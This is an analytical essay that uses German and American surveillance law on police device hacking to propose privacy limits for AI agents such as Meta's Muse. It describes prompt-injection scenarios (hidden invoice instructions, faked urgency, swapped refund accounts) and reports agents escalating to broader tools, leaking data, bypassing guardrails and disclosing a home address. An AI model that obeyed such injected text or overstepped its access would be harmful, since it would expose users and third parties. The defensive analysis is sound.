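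A maximum sentence is a crude measure of an offence's seriousness, but the police can't adjust it to suit an investigation. The court requires that seriousness to be clear from the criminal statute itself and doesn't accept a general clause that refers only to "especially serious" crimes.

The threshold still allows a good deal of hacking that has little to do with terrorism or murder, the reasons politicians usually give for it. *Polizei hackt alle fünf Tage mit Staatstrojanern* (Meister, 2026) reports that, according to official figures, German police obtained 97 orders for source interception in 2024 and carried out 64. They obtained 32 orders for remote search and carried out 15. Drug offences were the main reason for surveillance. Bavaria carried out five remote searches, four of them in drug cases. The figures don't break down source interception by offence, and the drug cases may all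 have met the threshold, since serious dealing carries long sentences.

### Remote search and the missing article

Remote search has its own, shorter list of offences. According to the ruling's headnotes, all of them carry a maximum sentence of more than five years, so remote search already met the standard that source interception had failed. The court did not review the list because it found that part of the complaint inadmissible.

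The provision on remote search failed on a formal ground. The German constitution requires a statute that restricts certain fundamental rights to name them by article. Remote search also captures live communications, so it restricts the secrecy of telecommunications, which Article 10 protects. The 2017 act cited Article 10 for its changes to source interception but not for remote search.

The law professor Safferling (2026) explains that the rule is meant to warn legislators and make them reflect. The BVerfG added that legislators who overlook a right also avoid a public debate about restricting it. Because the legislature can easily correct the omission and the court considered remote search important for fighting crime, it left the power in force until a new law replaces it, but set no deadline for that law.

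The legislature has since worked on other surveillance powers. The Bundesregierung's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (May 2026), would make internet providers store IP addresses. It would amend the Code of Criminal Procedure but leave both hacking provisions unchanged. Meister reports that the government also wants to let the Federal Police use spyware against people who haven't yet committed a crime. According to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026), a reform passed in November lets the intelligence services enter homes secretly, block data streams and disable servers.

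### Errands have no criminal code

Under the May bill, police could ask an online service for a suspect's basic account details whenever an investigation needed them. They would need a more serious reason to ask for the password, because it gives access to far more than those details do. They could request it only when pursuing certain crimes on the remote-search list.

Similarly, an agent looking up the date of a dinner might get access to one conversation, while an agent preparing a tax return might get access to a year of bank statements. But nobody has ranked errands the way a criminal code ranks offences, and any ranking would vary from person to person, since a forgotten dinner may matter more to one user than a tax refund does to another.

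The German scale also protects a suspect from police who want evidence. An agent's user, by contrast, benefits from the task and bears much of the risk, so they may reasonably accept a large risk for a small convenience. A rule that refused broad access because the task was trivial would often be paternalistic.

The other half of the German comparison, the severity of the intrusion, is easier to apply to agents. Most of the court's reasons for treating source interception as a more serious intrusion also apply to them. A program could rate a permission without judging the task, based on how much data the permission exposes, how revealing that data is, how long the access lasts and how many other people it affects. It could then require more deliberate approval for more intrusive permissions, perhaps one tap for a single conversation and a typed confirmation for the whole archive.

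Even when the user consents, the importance of a task should count in deciding whether an agent may read the data of people who gain nothing from it. If Ben's agent reads ten years of Anna's messages to settle a bet about an old holiday, Ben's consent doesn't make the bet a better reason to intrude on Anna's privacy.

### When other means would be much harder

Even in a murder case, German police may hack a device only if investigating the facts or finding the suspect by other means would be hopeless or much harder. This applies to both source interception and remote search. For source interception, breaking into the device must also be necessary to intercept the communications, particularly in unencrypted form. If a wiretap can capture a suspect's ordinary phone calls, hacking the phone to hear them isn't necessary. American wiretap law similarly requires officers to tell the judge what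 other methods they have tried, or why other methods would probably fail or be too dangerous.

The BVerfG warned against overestimating how much this condition limits the police, because its wording is broad. Almost any method is harder than reading a suspect's messages, and the statute doesn't define when "harder" becomes "much harder". A judge must also rely largely on the police to explain the alternatives.

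Under the equivalent rule, an agent would prefer a narrow interface to control of the whole screen. Suppose it needs last year's bank transactions for a tax return. The user could export them to a file, or the agent could use a read-only connection to the account, a logged-in browser session, or the whole desktop. It should take a broader route only if the narrower ones would make the task impossible or much harder, not just to save the user two minutes on the export.

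Necessity is easier to check for an agent than for the police, because a program can try narrower access first and record the result. But the program needs a strict definition of failure. In the tests by Yang, Bu and colleagues, many models turned to a more powerful tool after one or two temporary errors. A lost connection delays the task but doesn't rule out completing it with narrower access, so the program should retry before offering broader access.

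It also has to judge how narrow access is by the data exposed rather than the method used. A file with every transaction since 2015 exposes more than a screenshot of last month's statement does, and the file stays on the disk afterwards. An export is the narrower choice only if the user can limit it to the right account and year.

Developers already have some of the necessary parts. In October 2026, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues examined the documentation of 22 technology and AI companies for *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) and found that 16 use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools and data, in their own products. These connections can be very broad, but developers can add checkpoints that filter what passes through them. The paper also describes AirGapAgent, an earlier system in which a separate component gives the agent only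 the user data its task requires.

They regard the problem as unsolved, because it is hard to tell from a request in ordinary language which data it needs. Preparing a tax return, for example, may require a document that nobody thought of at the start. The program would then have to reassess what access is necessary during the task, starting with the narrowest route to that document.

### Using the data again

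German police who have collected data lawfully may still be barred from using it for another purpose. The main rules come from the Federal Constitutional Court's *BVerfGE 141, 220* (2016), a judgment on a law that let the Federal Criminal Police Office carry out secret surveillance to prevent international terrorism.

The court distinguished further use from a change of purpose. Further use means that the same authority uses the data in the same field of work, to protect the same interests and to prevent or prosecute the same offences. Anything else is a change of purpose and must pass a test that lawyers call hypothetical re-collection. The new purpose must be important enough that the constitution would allow the police to collect the data again for that purpose by comparably intrusive means.

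The court set stricter conditions for data from hacked devices and bugged homes:

| Later use | Data from other secret surveillance | Data from hacked devices or bugged homes |
|---|---|---|
| Further use for the same purpose | Police may treat it as a lead without a new specific danger | The danger required for the original collection must exist again |
| Change of purpose | An equally weighty purpose and a specific lead | An equally weighty purpose, and the danger required for the original collection |

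Suppose the police search a phone remotely to prevent a bombing and find a message about a stolen bicycle. They couldn't have hacked the phone to investigate the theft, so they may not use the message for that purpose. If they find a detailed plan to kill a witness, they can probably use it, because preventing the murder is equally important and the danger is real. A vague remark that someone "will be sorry" is unlikely to be enough.

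Under these rules, the court rejected a provision that let the Federal Criminal Police Office reuse data to protect witnesses and other people, because it was not specific enough. The court also rejected a provision that let the office pass data to other authorities to prevent terrorism in general, without a specific lead. And it objected to keeping data for future uses that the law described only in general terms.

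Justice Eichberger disagreed with parts of the judgment. He thought the court shouldn't have set such detailed requirements, because assessing the threat is a matter for the legislature. His objection has less force for agents, where the alternative to detailed rules is often a company's own privacy policy.

### From one task to a profile or a model

For an agent, the equivalent test is whether the user would have given it the same data for the new purpose. Suppose an agent has read a year of bank statements to prepare a tax return. If the user would also have shared them to find cheaper insurance, the agent can confirm this with a short question. The user is much less likely to have shared them so that the agent's maker could work out which users gamble or see a therapist.

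The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, generally allows a new use of data without fresh consent if it is compatible with the original purpose. Compatibility depends on the link between the two purposes, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences and the safeguards. This test gives companies more room than hypothetical re-collection would, especially if they describe the original purpose broadly.

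Kochar and colleagues point out that companies tend to describe their purposes broadly, for example as "improving services". A company with such a broad purpose rarely needs a new one. Kochar and colleagues would instead limit data to what the user's authorised task requires, and allow exceptions only with demonstrably informed consent. Similarly, the German court objected to vaguely described future uses.

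A company that keeps data in-house still needs a justification for using it for a new purpose. Kochar and colleagues report that OpenAI says it selects ads in ChatGPT through an internal system and gives advertisers neither raw conversations nor memories. This limits who sees the data, but the German rules on a change of purpose apply even when data stays with the authority that collected it. By analogy, OpenAI would need a separate justification to choose ads using bank records that an agent had accessed.

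Using someone's data to train a model is harder to justify than using it for another task for that user. The company may be unable to undo the training, and the resulting model will serve millions of people for purposes that nobody can list in advance. If a user shares bank statements for a tax return, that is no reason to think they would have shared them for training. The company should therefore ask for separate permission to train on them, and the agent should still finish the return if the user refuses.

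Such a rule would limit what developers can learn from real tasks about how agents fail, including through prompt injection, and the users who volunteer their data may not be typical. A company could lessen these problems by asking for one finished task at a time and showing the user exactly what it would keep. Ben still couldn't agree on Anna's behalf, so the company would have to remove her messages or justify using them in some other way.

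Existing privacy tools mostly rely on users to object. Global Privacy Control, for example, is a browser signal that users can send to opt out of websites selling or sharing their data. California will require every browser to include it from 2027, and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have taken enforcement action over it. With an opt-out, a new use of the data goes ahead unless the user objects, whereas the German police must justify a new use first.

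Agents also make a user's objection harder to pass on. A browser can attach the signal to every request it sends. But when an agent books a trip, it may give the user's name and dates to a travel company's agent, which passes them to a hotel's agent and a booking system. The user typically knows only their own agent. Kochar and colleagues built eight prototypes to show how such preferences could be passed along with the data. The German court also applies its purpose rules to transfers between authorities. If the same rules applied to agents, a hotel's agent that received the dates for a booking would need a new reason to use them for marketing.

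### A changed task and a false purpose

Users often change their minds partway through a task. While the agent is working on the tax return, the user might ask it to check whether they can afford a new car. This is a new purpose, but the request itself justifies using the bank statements, and asking the user to confirm again would only annoy them.

A new request doesn't justify using everything the agent has already read. An agent preparing a tax return may have opened the user's bank statements and, to claim a medical deduction, a therapist's invoices. If the user then asks it to email a car dealer about payment terms, it shouldn't use the invoices. The program running the agent could keep the agent's memory and check each document against the new task, so that the bank statements remain available and the invoices don't. This would be less wasteful than wiping the memory, but the program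 would have to correctly identify what each document is and what the new task needs.

A user is much freer than the police to change the purpose of access, because the data is largely the user's own. Users have less of this freedom with other people's data. Suppose Ben asks his agent for the date of a dinner with Anna, then for a list of everything she has said about her marriage. His second request is clear, but its clarity does not protect Anna.

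Prompt injection is a harder case because it can supply a convincing purpose. An invoice might contain hidden instructions to send the user's medical letters to a particular address, supposedly because the tax office needs them. Because this reason fits the user's task, an agent that judges purpose from everything it has read may conclude that the new access is justified.

The purpose therefore has to come from the user's request, which the program should record before the agent opens any outside material. A police officer can't extend a warrant because a message on the suspect's phone says the judge would approve, but the officer can take the message to the judge as a reason for a new order. Similarly, an agent could bring the supposed demand to the user, as long as the program shows the user that it came from a vendor's invoice, though some users would still approve it.

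Giving an agent more access when the stakes are higher creates another opening for attackers. They will fake emergencies, perhaps by emailing a warning that the user's account will close within the hour. The program shouldn't accept a stranger's text as evidence of urgency or purpose.

Purpose limits can't stop an attack that stays within the task. An attacker could hide text instructing the agent to replace the user's bank account for the tax refund with the attacker's own. The agent would still be using permitted data to prepare the return, so it wouldn't violate the purpose limit. To prevent this, the program would need a limit on the action itself, such as letting only the user change the account number.

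## Minimisation: handling irrelevant and intimate material

Even a wiretap limited to one phone, one month and one drug case will pick up calls between a suspect and her mother. Tighter limits on scope, duration or purpose won't prevent this, because officers can't tell what a call is about until they have heard part of it. Minimisation means avoiding, filtering or deleting material that the authorised task doesn't need. American law mostly requires officers to stop listening to irrelevant calls. German law gives its strongest protection to intimate material, even when it would help the police.

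### When officers must stop listening

Under the federal wiretap statute, officers must minimise their interception of conversations the order doesn't cover. An officer usually listens to the start of a call, stops listening if it is unrelated to the crime, and checks back now and then in case the subject has changed.

The statute doesn't specify how hard officers must try to minimise interception. In January 1970, a judge let the agents in *Scott v. United States* (1978) tap a phone in Washington, D.C., to investigate a drug conspiracy. The agents knew that the order required them to minimise, but they made no attempt to do so. Over the next month they intercepted virtually every call, although only about 40% concerned drugs.

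The Supreme Court still ruled for the government, seven to two. It held that courts must judge officers' conduct objectively, by what they knew at the time, and that a bad motive doesn't make otherwise reasonable listening unlawful. Many of the irrelevant calls, such as wrong numbers, ended before the officers could have stopped listening. Others were ambiguous, and the Court accepted that officers may have to hear everything at first to learn which kinds of call they can skip. Seven calls between the phone's subscriber and her mother were harder to justify. None turned out to be relevant, but the mother had mentioned some "business" she didn't want to discuss on the phone, and the Court declined to find it unreasonable that the officers had listened.

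The test is lenient towards officers who ignore their orders, as Justice Brennan complained in his dissent. But it suits software well, because it is hard to say what an AI agent intended and much easier to list what it opened and ask whether the task reasonably required it. An agent that reads ten conversations to find the date of a dinner with Anna would fail the test if Anna's conversation obviously contained the answer.

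The American method works badly for bulk copying because it assumes that someone is listening live. A program that copies an archive finishes before anyone reads any of it, so nobody can stop the copying when it reaches irrelevant material. Congress faced this problem in 1986, when it extended the wiretap law to electronic messages. In its report, a Senate committee accepted that nobody can listen to a computer transmission and decide when to stop. The committee expected the first officials who reviewed the material to delete the irrelevant parts and pass on only the rest.

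Such a review limits who reads the material, but the police have already collected it. The duty to minimise is also part of the wiretap law, so it doesn't automatically cover old files that spyware copies from a phone's storage.

### The core area of private life

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* concerned hidden microphones in people's homes. Germany had amended its constitution in 1998 to permit them. The court upheld the amendment but found that the statute implementing it didn't adequately protect the core area of private life.

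The core includes people's feelings, highly personal reflections and sexuality, whether they are alone or confiding in someone they trust. The court derived the core's protection from human dignity and made it absolute, so even investigating a terrible crime can't justify intruding on it. A conversation about a crime that someone has committed falls outside the core. But a conversation in which a suspect talks only about his feelings stays protected, even if it might reveal his motive.

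Before the police switch on a microphone, they must predict whether they are likely to hear intimate material. The court told them to consider where the conversation will take place and who will be there. Talk on business premises is usually about business, whereas talk in a home may well be intimate, and the court saw no point in distinguishing the bedroom from the kitchen. If a suspect is alone or only with close family or other confidants, the police must not listen unless there are specific signs that the conversation will concern a crime. Conversations with a priest as a spiritual counsellor or with a defence lawyer are also strongly protected, as are some conversations with a doctor.

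If the prediction is wrong and the conversation becomes intimate, the police must stop listening, delete the recording and not use it, even as a lead. The court also wanted an independent body to decide what the police could use, since the people recorded usually couldn't challenge its use themselves.

The court addressed the problem that police may need to hear part of a conversation to know whether they may listen to it. They may not intrude on the core just to check whether a conversation falls within it. If nothing suggests in advance that a conversation will be intimate, they may listen with "utmost restraint" to find out whether it is useful. The court said this may require a person to listen live, because an unattended recorder can't stop when the subject changes.

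### Why remote searches don't have to stop

German law carried part of this protection over to device hacking. The police may not carry out a remote search if there are factual signs that it would produce *only* core material, but a phone nearly always contains something else, so this ban rarely applies. They must also use technical means, as far as possible, to avoid collecting core material. If they collect some anyway, they must delete it immediately or let a court decide whether they can use it.

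The statute doesn't require police to break off a remote search when it captures something intimate, and in Trojaner II the BVerfG held that it doesn't have to. Collection from a device is mostly automatic, so often nobody is there to notice. Even an officer reading along may not understand the language or know how two people are related. The court's main reason was that a phone runs many activities at once, such as a message to a spouse, a bank transfer and a backup. A microphone in a living room picks up one conversation, and the police can switch it off. Stopping all collection from a phone because of one intimate message would end a lawful search, and the court thought a partial stop would be very hard to define.

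The court also reasoned that the data on a device is as private as life inside a home only when taken as a whole, and that individual items typically are not. This reasoning is less persuasive in 2026 than it would have been in 2004, because many people now enter things into their phones that they would never say aloud at home.

The practical argument is better, but it depends on how well software can recognise intimate material. If an available filter can find and isolate such material, the BVerfG says the police must use it and may not access what it isolates. Better language models should therefore make the duty stricter over time. Developers of agents can't easily argue that automatic collection makes sorting impossible, because their agents can read what they collect.

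French law adds a limit at the end of the process. Officers who use data capture write up whatever helps to establish the truth, but they may not leave passages about someone's private life in the case file if they are unrelated to the offences in the order. Although an officer still reads everything first, the rule can keep an affair, for example, from the lawyers, judges and co-defendants who may read the file.

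### Before the screenshot

It is best to filter material before the agent reads it. Just as a police officer can predict what a microphone will pick up, the program that runs the agent can filter by app, sender and date without reading any content. It could skip conversations with a partner, therapist or lawyer unless the user's request concerns them. For example, if Anna is the user's wife, a question about dinner with her justifies opening their conversation, but not reading all of it.

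Such predictions will sometimes be wrong, as when a colleague describes a miscarriage in an email with the subject line "Thursday's meeting". The German court anticipated the same problem in offices, where an intimate conversation gets full protection once its nature becomes clear. The equivalent for an agent would be to close the email, keep nothing from it and carry on with the task.

Screenshots make minimisation harder because, even with other apps hidden, an inbox shows subject lines from every sender and a notification can appear at any moment. The program could silence notifications during a task and search for Anna's messages instead of displaying the inbox. It should also avoid taking screenshots it doesn't need, since stored ones can leak.

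### Before the data reaches the model

If the model runs on a company's servers, the user's device can remove details before sending anything. Removing them later protects the user from fewer people. Kochar and colleagues point out that some requests pass through intermediaries such as OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to different AI companies and can inspect their contents. According to Grantham-Philips, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots work on their own cloud computers. For those agents, a filter has to sit between the user's accounts and the cloud computer to remove details in time.

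In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) tested how much a filter can remove from ordinary prompts before the model becomes less useful. They searched for the version of each prompt that revealed the least while still producing a good answer. GPT-5 still answered well with 85.7% of the sensitive details removed, compared with 19.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. But models were poor at predicting which details could be removed, and tended to make a detail vaguer when they could have deleted it.

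These were questions to a chatbot, and an agent often needs exact details. A chatbot can discuss back pain without the patient's name, but an agent needs the name to book an appointment. Still, the results suggest that many requests contain far more personal information than a strong model needs, and that asking the model is an unreliable way to find out what it needs.

AirGapAgent addresses a different danger, that a stranger may invent a situation that makes it seem appropriate to hand over private information. One component sees the user's data and the task, but never the stranger's messages, and selects the data for the task. A second component talks to the stranger and has only the selected data. In tests on an agent built on Gemini Ultra, a Google model from 2023, one deceptive message reduced the share of user data the agent protected from 94% to 45%. AirGapAgent protected 97%.

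That protection is worth having, but withholding data can also make a task fail, as sometimes happened with Noyan's task-scoped permissions. For example, booking a dinner may require information about an allergy that the selecting component left out because it was medical.

### Throwaway agents

Kochar and colleagues list the irrelevant material that stays in a model's running context among the unsolved problems of minimisation in agents.

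Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, propose a design called AgentSandbox that limits how long such material lasts. It works like this for a trip to Paris:

1. A persistent agent keeps the user's long-term profile but never deals with outside services.
2. A data minimiser selects the details needed for the trip.
3. A temporary agent receives those details and searches for flights. A firewall checks everything it sends and receives.
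4. A response filter checks the results before the persistent agent gets them.
5. The system discards the temporary agent.

Suppose a compromised flight-search service returns a note instructing the agent to pay an attacker $500. The firewall is supposed to catch the note. If it doesn't, the temporary agent has little of the user's data, and the malicious instruction disappears with the agent when the task ends. Zhang and colleagues report that their system remained highly useful with and without attacks while substantially reducing privacy risks.

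The data minimiser adjusts its rules based on task outcomes, using a score that balances usefulness against privacy. A failed booking is easy to notice, but an unnecessary disclosure may have no visible effect for months, so the score could easily favour disclosure. When the minimiser can't determine whether releasing a detail is justified, the system can ask the user for a reason to release it, though this adds another interruption.

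The persistent agent still holds the whole profile. In its 2004 judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court treated surveillance as incompatible with human dignity if it was so complete that it could yield a profile of someone's personality. A user may want an assistant that knows them well, but their friends have not agreed to be in its memory. The profile could leave out what friends say about themselves unless the user asks the agent to remember it.

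### The address Muse gave away

The last chance to filter is before the agent shares material with anyone else, as in the French rule about the file. In *PrivacyLens* (2024), Shao, Li and colleagues asked models to carry out everyday tasks, such as writing a message, with access to sensitive information. GPT-4 leaked some of it in 25.68% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 38.69%, despite instructions to protect privacy. The models did much better when asked directly whether sharing the information would be acceptable. This gap between their answers and their actions is a reason to check outgoing messages separately, though newer models may well leak less.

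In late September 2026, Muse gave Matt Robb's home address to a buyer, the kind of disclosure such a check would have to catch. When Sood (2026) reported the incident in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Robb later traced the disclosure to his "always allow" setting. According to Grantham-Philips, the address was on his Marketplace profile as the pickup location, and Muse supplied it when the buyer asked.

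A filter that removed irrelevant data would probably have let the address through, because a buyer collecting a keyboard needs to know where to go. Robb complained that he hadn't accepted the offer or agreed to a visit.

The theory of contextual integrity explains the mistake better than relevance does. As Kochar and colleagues summarise it, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. Here a seller's agent gave a buyer the seller's pickup address. Only the terms were wrong, because sellers normally give out an address after agreeing to a sale and a time.

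Meta says Muse can log in to sites and pay for things without seeing the user's passwords or payment details, Techlicious reports. A similar method for the address would have helped. Muse would put a placeholder in its message, and a separate program would insert the real address only after Robb had confirmed the pickup. Until then, the buyer could have the neighbourhood, which is enough to decide whether the journey is worthwhile.

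This would add one more approval request. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta designed Muse to ask only about more sensitive actions, partly so that users don't approve requests without thinking. That policy is sensible, but sending a stranger to someone's home at night should count as sensitive.

Minimisation wouldn't have prevented Muse's other mistake. For a different item, it seemingly suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Muse needed the minimum to bargain, so hiding it would have made things worse. A simple program could have blocked any offer below the minimum.

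### Reading something to learn that it is irrelevant

A message's sender and date don't always show whether it is relevant. If the user has forgotten who invited them to dinner, finding the invitation means reading messages from many people. A search for the word "dinner" would miss "shall we eat at mine on Thursday?"

One solution is to give the reading to a separate filter and pass only its selections to the main agent. Suppose the user received 1,200 messages last month, 100 of them from Anna, and ten of hers concern the dinner. The filter correctly passes 95% of relevant messages but also lets through 5% of irrelevant ones:

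| Approach | Irrelevant messages the filter reads | Irrelevant messages that reach the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whole month, no filter | 0 | 1,190 |
| Whole month, with filter | 1,190 | About 60 |
| Anna's messages, no filter | 0 | 90 |
| Anna's messages, with filter | 90 | About 5 |

When the agent searches the whole month, even this fairly accurate filter gives it about six irrelevant messages for every relevant one. Restricting the search to Anna removes nearly as many irrelevant messages as the filter does, and it avoids reading everyone else's messages. The filter will also cause about one request in 20 to fail if only one message contains the date.

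Whether it matters that the filter reads a message depends partly on what the filter can do afterwards. A police officer who overhears talk of an affair can't forget it and may be tempted to use it. Developers can build a filter that runs on the user's device, has no internet access, deletes each message after checking it and outputs only a list of message numbers. A malicious message could then trick the filter into choosing the wrong messages, but not into sending them to a stranger. The main agent would still need its own protection against anything malicious that got through.

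German law doesn't regard automatic reading as harmless, though. In December 2018, the Federal Constitutional Court held that police cameras interfere with drivers' rights when they check licence plates against a wanted list, even if there is no match and the system deletes the plate immediately. The court had taken the opposite view ten years earlier. An agent's user can consent to a similar check of their own messages, and the friends who wrote to them have much less to fear from a filter on the user's laptop than from a police camera. But those friends would have good reason to object if the filter ran on a company's server and kept copies for debugging.

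Filters can't narrow what the agent reads for some requests, such as finding which of yesterday's messages need a reply. If one of those messages is from a friend whose marriage is ending, the agent can tell the user that the friend is waiting for a reply, leave details of the marriage out of its notes, and keep the message out of all other tasks.

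## Approval, supervision and logs: how access is checked

Suspects who don't know about the spyware on their phone can't complain when it copies too much, so someone else has to check that the police stay within their limits. A judge can check before the police enter the device, a supervisor can check while the software is running, and, if the police have kept a log, a court can check afterwards. An agent's user knows about the agent and can do some of this checking themselves, but may see little beyond what the agent reports.

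### Why a judge decides

Investigators are badly placed to approve their own searches because they want evidence and usually already have a suspect. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Johnson v. United States* (1948) that a neutral magistrate should decide, rather than an officer engaged in "the often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime".

The Court applied this strictly in *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971). After the murder of a teenage girl, the state's attorney general took charge of the investigation. State law also let him act as a justice of the peace, and in that role he signed a warrant to search the suspect's car. New Hampshire argued that any magistrate would have signed it on the same evidence. The Court still held the warrant invalid because the man who signed it was running the investigation.

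An approver can also lose independence by taking part in the search. In *Lo-Ji Sales v. New York* (1979), a town justice signed a warrant naming two films, then went with the officers to the adult bookshop and decided there what else they should seize. The Court held that he had become part of the search party.

Officers seeking approval in advance must also write down whom they suspect, and why, before they know what is on the device, so they can't later adjust the justification to fit what they found. In urgent cases, German law lets a prosecutor order source interception without prior court approval, but the order lapses unless a court confirms it within three working days.

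The judge hears only from the police, which is the system's weakness. Approval also comes before the software has collected anything, so approval can't show whether officers later go too far.

### Supervision in Austria

In 2018, Austria passed a law that would have let the police secretly install a program on a suspect's device to read encrypted messages. It was due to take effect on 1 April 2020, but the Constitutional Court struck it down on 11 December 2019. The *Report on a rule of law and human rights compliant regulation* by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, summarises the court's reasons.

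The law required a prosecutor to order the surveillance and a court to authorise it. A legal protection officer, an official who watches over the rights of people under surveillance, could inspect all the documents and observe how the police were carrying out the order at any time. The court reviewing the law still found these checks inadequate. It required effective, independent supervision from the start of the surveillance to its end, and the law did not guarantee that the officer could provide this in practice.

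The decision had other grounds. The law didn't confine the program to sufficiently serious offences and allowed the police to enter homes secretly to install it. The court might therefore have struck down parts of the law even if the supervision had been excellent.

The court's distinction between a right to look and an ability to supervise is still useful. Someone who reads the documents learns only what the police wrote down. To supervise the program and keep it from also copying a photo album, that person would need to see what it is sending, understand it and be able to stop it.

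In Trojaner II, the German court made a similar observation, that often nobody is watching while the software collects data, but treated it as a reason not to require the police to stop collecting. The Austrian approach is more demanding and better suits software that can do a lot of damage between human checks. In July 2025, Austria's parliament passed a new law on reading encrypted messages, this time for the domestic intelligence service.

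Users of agents are in much the same position as the legal protection officer. According to Axios, Muse works in a browser that the user can see. But it also keeps working after the user closes the app, which is a large part of its appeal, and people who delegate an errand rarely want to watch every click.

### The German log

Checking afterwards requires a record. The statutory text in the BVerfG's 2025 ruling requires German police to log four items each time they use the hacking tool:

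1. which tool they used, and when;
2. which device they entered, and any changes to it that weren't merely fleeting;
3. enough information to establish which data they collected;
4. which unit carried out the measure.

The duty covers source interception and remote search. Its third item doesn't require a second copy of the data. A list of message numbers could be enough if someone can match the numbers to the messages.

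The statute requires the use of up-to-date technology to protect copied data against tampering, but doesn't prescribe a method. A common method is to compute a hash, a short string of characters that a program derives from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a different hash. If the police record the hash when they copy a chat, a defence expert can compute it again a year later and check whether the two match.

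The same method can protect the log, which the statute's sentence on copied data doesn't mention. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters or removes an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. But someone who controls the whole log could rebuild the chain, so the police would have to periodically deposit the latest hash with a court or another outside body. Even then, a hash shows only that nobody changed an entry after writing it. The entry could have been false from the start, or an officer could have left another out.

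### Telling the people affected

A log is of little use to someone who doesn't know the surveillance took place. Section 101 of the German Code of Criminal Procedure requires the authorities to notify the people affected as soon as they can do so without endangering the investigation or anyone's life, health or liberty. For source interception, the people affected include those who communicated with the suspect. For a remote search, they are the target and anyone else the search considerably affected.

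The authorities can postpone notifying people, but they need a court's agreement if they still haven't done so 12 months after a source interception ends, or six months after a remote search. Once notified, people have two weeks to ask a court to review whether the surveillance was lawful and whether the police carried it out properly.

American wiretap law sets a shorter period. A judge must ensure that the people named in the order are notified within 90 days after the surveillance ends, but can postpone this for good cause. The judge also decides whether to notify the other people on the calls.

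An agent's user already knows that the agent exists, but needs to know what it opened. Anna, who wrote some of the messages it opened, may not know that the agent exists or that it opened them. Notifying every sender each time an agent opened a message would be absurd, and most people would soon ignore the notices.

An exception in the German statute could help here. The authorities don't have to notify someone if the interception affected them only slightly and they presumably have no interest in hearing about it. By the same standard, an agent wouldn't need to tell Anna that it had looked up the date of a dinner, but someone should tell her if it sent her medical news to a stranger.

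### Muse and Sentinel

Meta launched Muse in September 2026 with a second program, Sentinel, that checks Muse's actions. Meta (2026) says Sentinel runs on the same cloud computer as Muse but is separate from it at the system level, and that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user.

Users also choose which apps to connect and how much access to give. For example, they can let Muse read email but not send it. According to Axios, they can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time, much as a warrant limits scope and duration. Meta promises users a "complete audit trail" of what Muse has done and plans to do.

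Separating the two programs is a good idea for the same reason that the attorney general shouldn't have signed his own warrant. If a hidden instruction in an email takes over Muse, Muse can't approve the action the email's author wants. But Sentinel has to base its decision on something other than the text that misled Muse, or the same email may mislead both. Meta's announcement doesn't explain what Sentinel reads before it decides.

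A gate on outgoing internet traffic also can do little to limit reading, because Muse can read a private message that is already on its cloud computer without sending anything out. Reuters' Signal tests showed that settings for connected apps don't protect a message that Muse can reach by another route.

Meta employees reported failures around the time of the launch. Paul wrote for Reuters that when someone asked an agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, the agent got around its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. Other testers were delighted, including one who called Muse "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon. Internal tests are meant to find such problems, so one failure doesn't show how often Sentinel fails now.

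According to a report from November, an employee who used Muse for news about fishing weather received a message that also gave balances for a Capital One and a Charles Schwab account. He had never discussed banking with Muse and was afraid that the figures belonged to someone else. Meta said that many such messages were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that the company had already dealt with them. Paul reports that Reuters couldn't establish whether the data was real. Someone allowed to read a log of where Muse got each figure could find out.

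Gear Live's *Meta's Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026) praises the design but objects that Sentinel is a Meta program approving a Meta agent's requests on a Meta server, and that Meta writes the audit trail. This objection is valid when a user is in a dispute with Meta. It matters less when a stranger attacks the user through Muse, because Meta then has good reason to want Sentinel to work.

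Meta plans to offer a version later this year that encrypts the whole cloud computer with a key only the user holds. This would stop Meta from reading the data, but Meta would still write Sentinel's rules. Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what Muse does, so users bear the risk if a check they can't inspect fails.

### When users stop reading the question

Sentinel refers some decisions back to the user, who is in a worse position than a judge to make them. A judge receives a written application with reasons, can ask questions and has no personal interest in the outcome, while the user sees a box on the screen, often in the middle of something else, and wants the task finished. Muse requests approval only for more sensitive actions, partly to keep users from approving by reflex.

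Another way to reduce the number of requests is to predict the answers. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which of their data it could share in scenarios about subjects such as health, finance and entertainment. People's choices depended on the context but were fairly consistent within it, and different people often made similar choices.

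The researchers then built a permission assistant that combines two methods. A language model infers what the user would decide about a new piece of data, using some of the user's past decisions as examples. Collaborative filtering, which shopping sites use for recommendations, adds the choices of people with similar preferences. The permission assistant should be part of the program that runs the agent, where the agent's own model cannot access it directly.

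The last column below shows what the reported accuracy would mean for a user whose agent needs 20 decisions a day, or 7,300 a year:

| What the assistant has to go on | Accuracy | Wrong decisions per 7,300 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the user's past decisions | 66.9% | About 2,420 |
| The user's past decisions | 85.1% | About 1,090 |
| The same, counting only high-confidence predictions | 94.4% | About 410 |

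Decisions from just one to four earlier queries improved accuracy by 10.8%. The high-confidence figure excludes the harder cases, which the assistant would presumably have to pass to the user.

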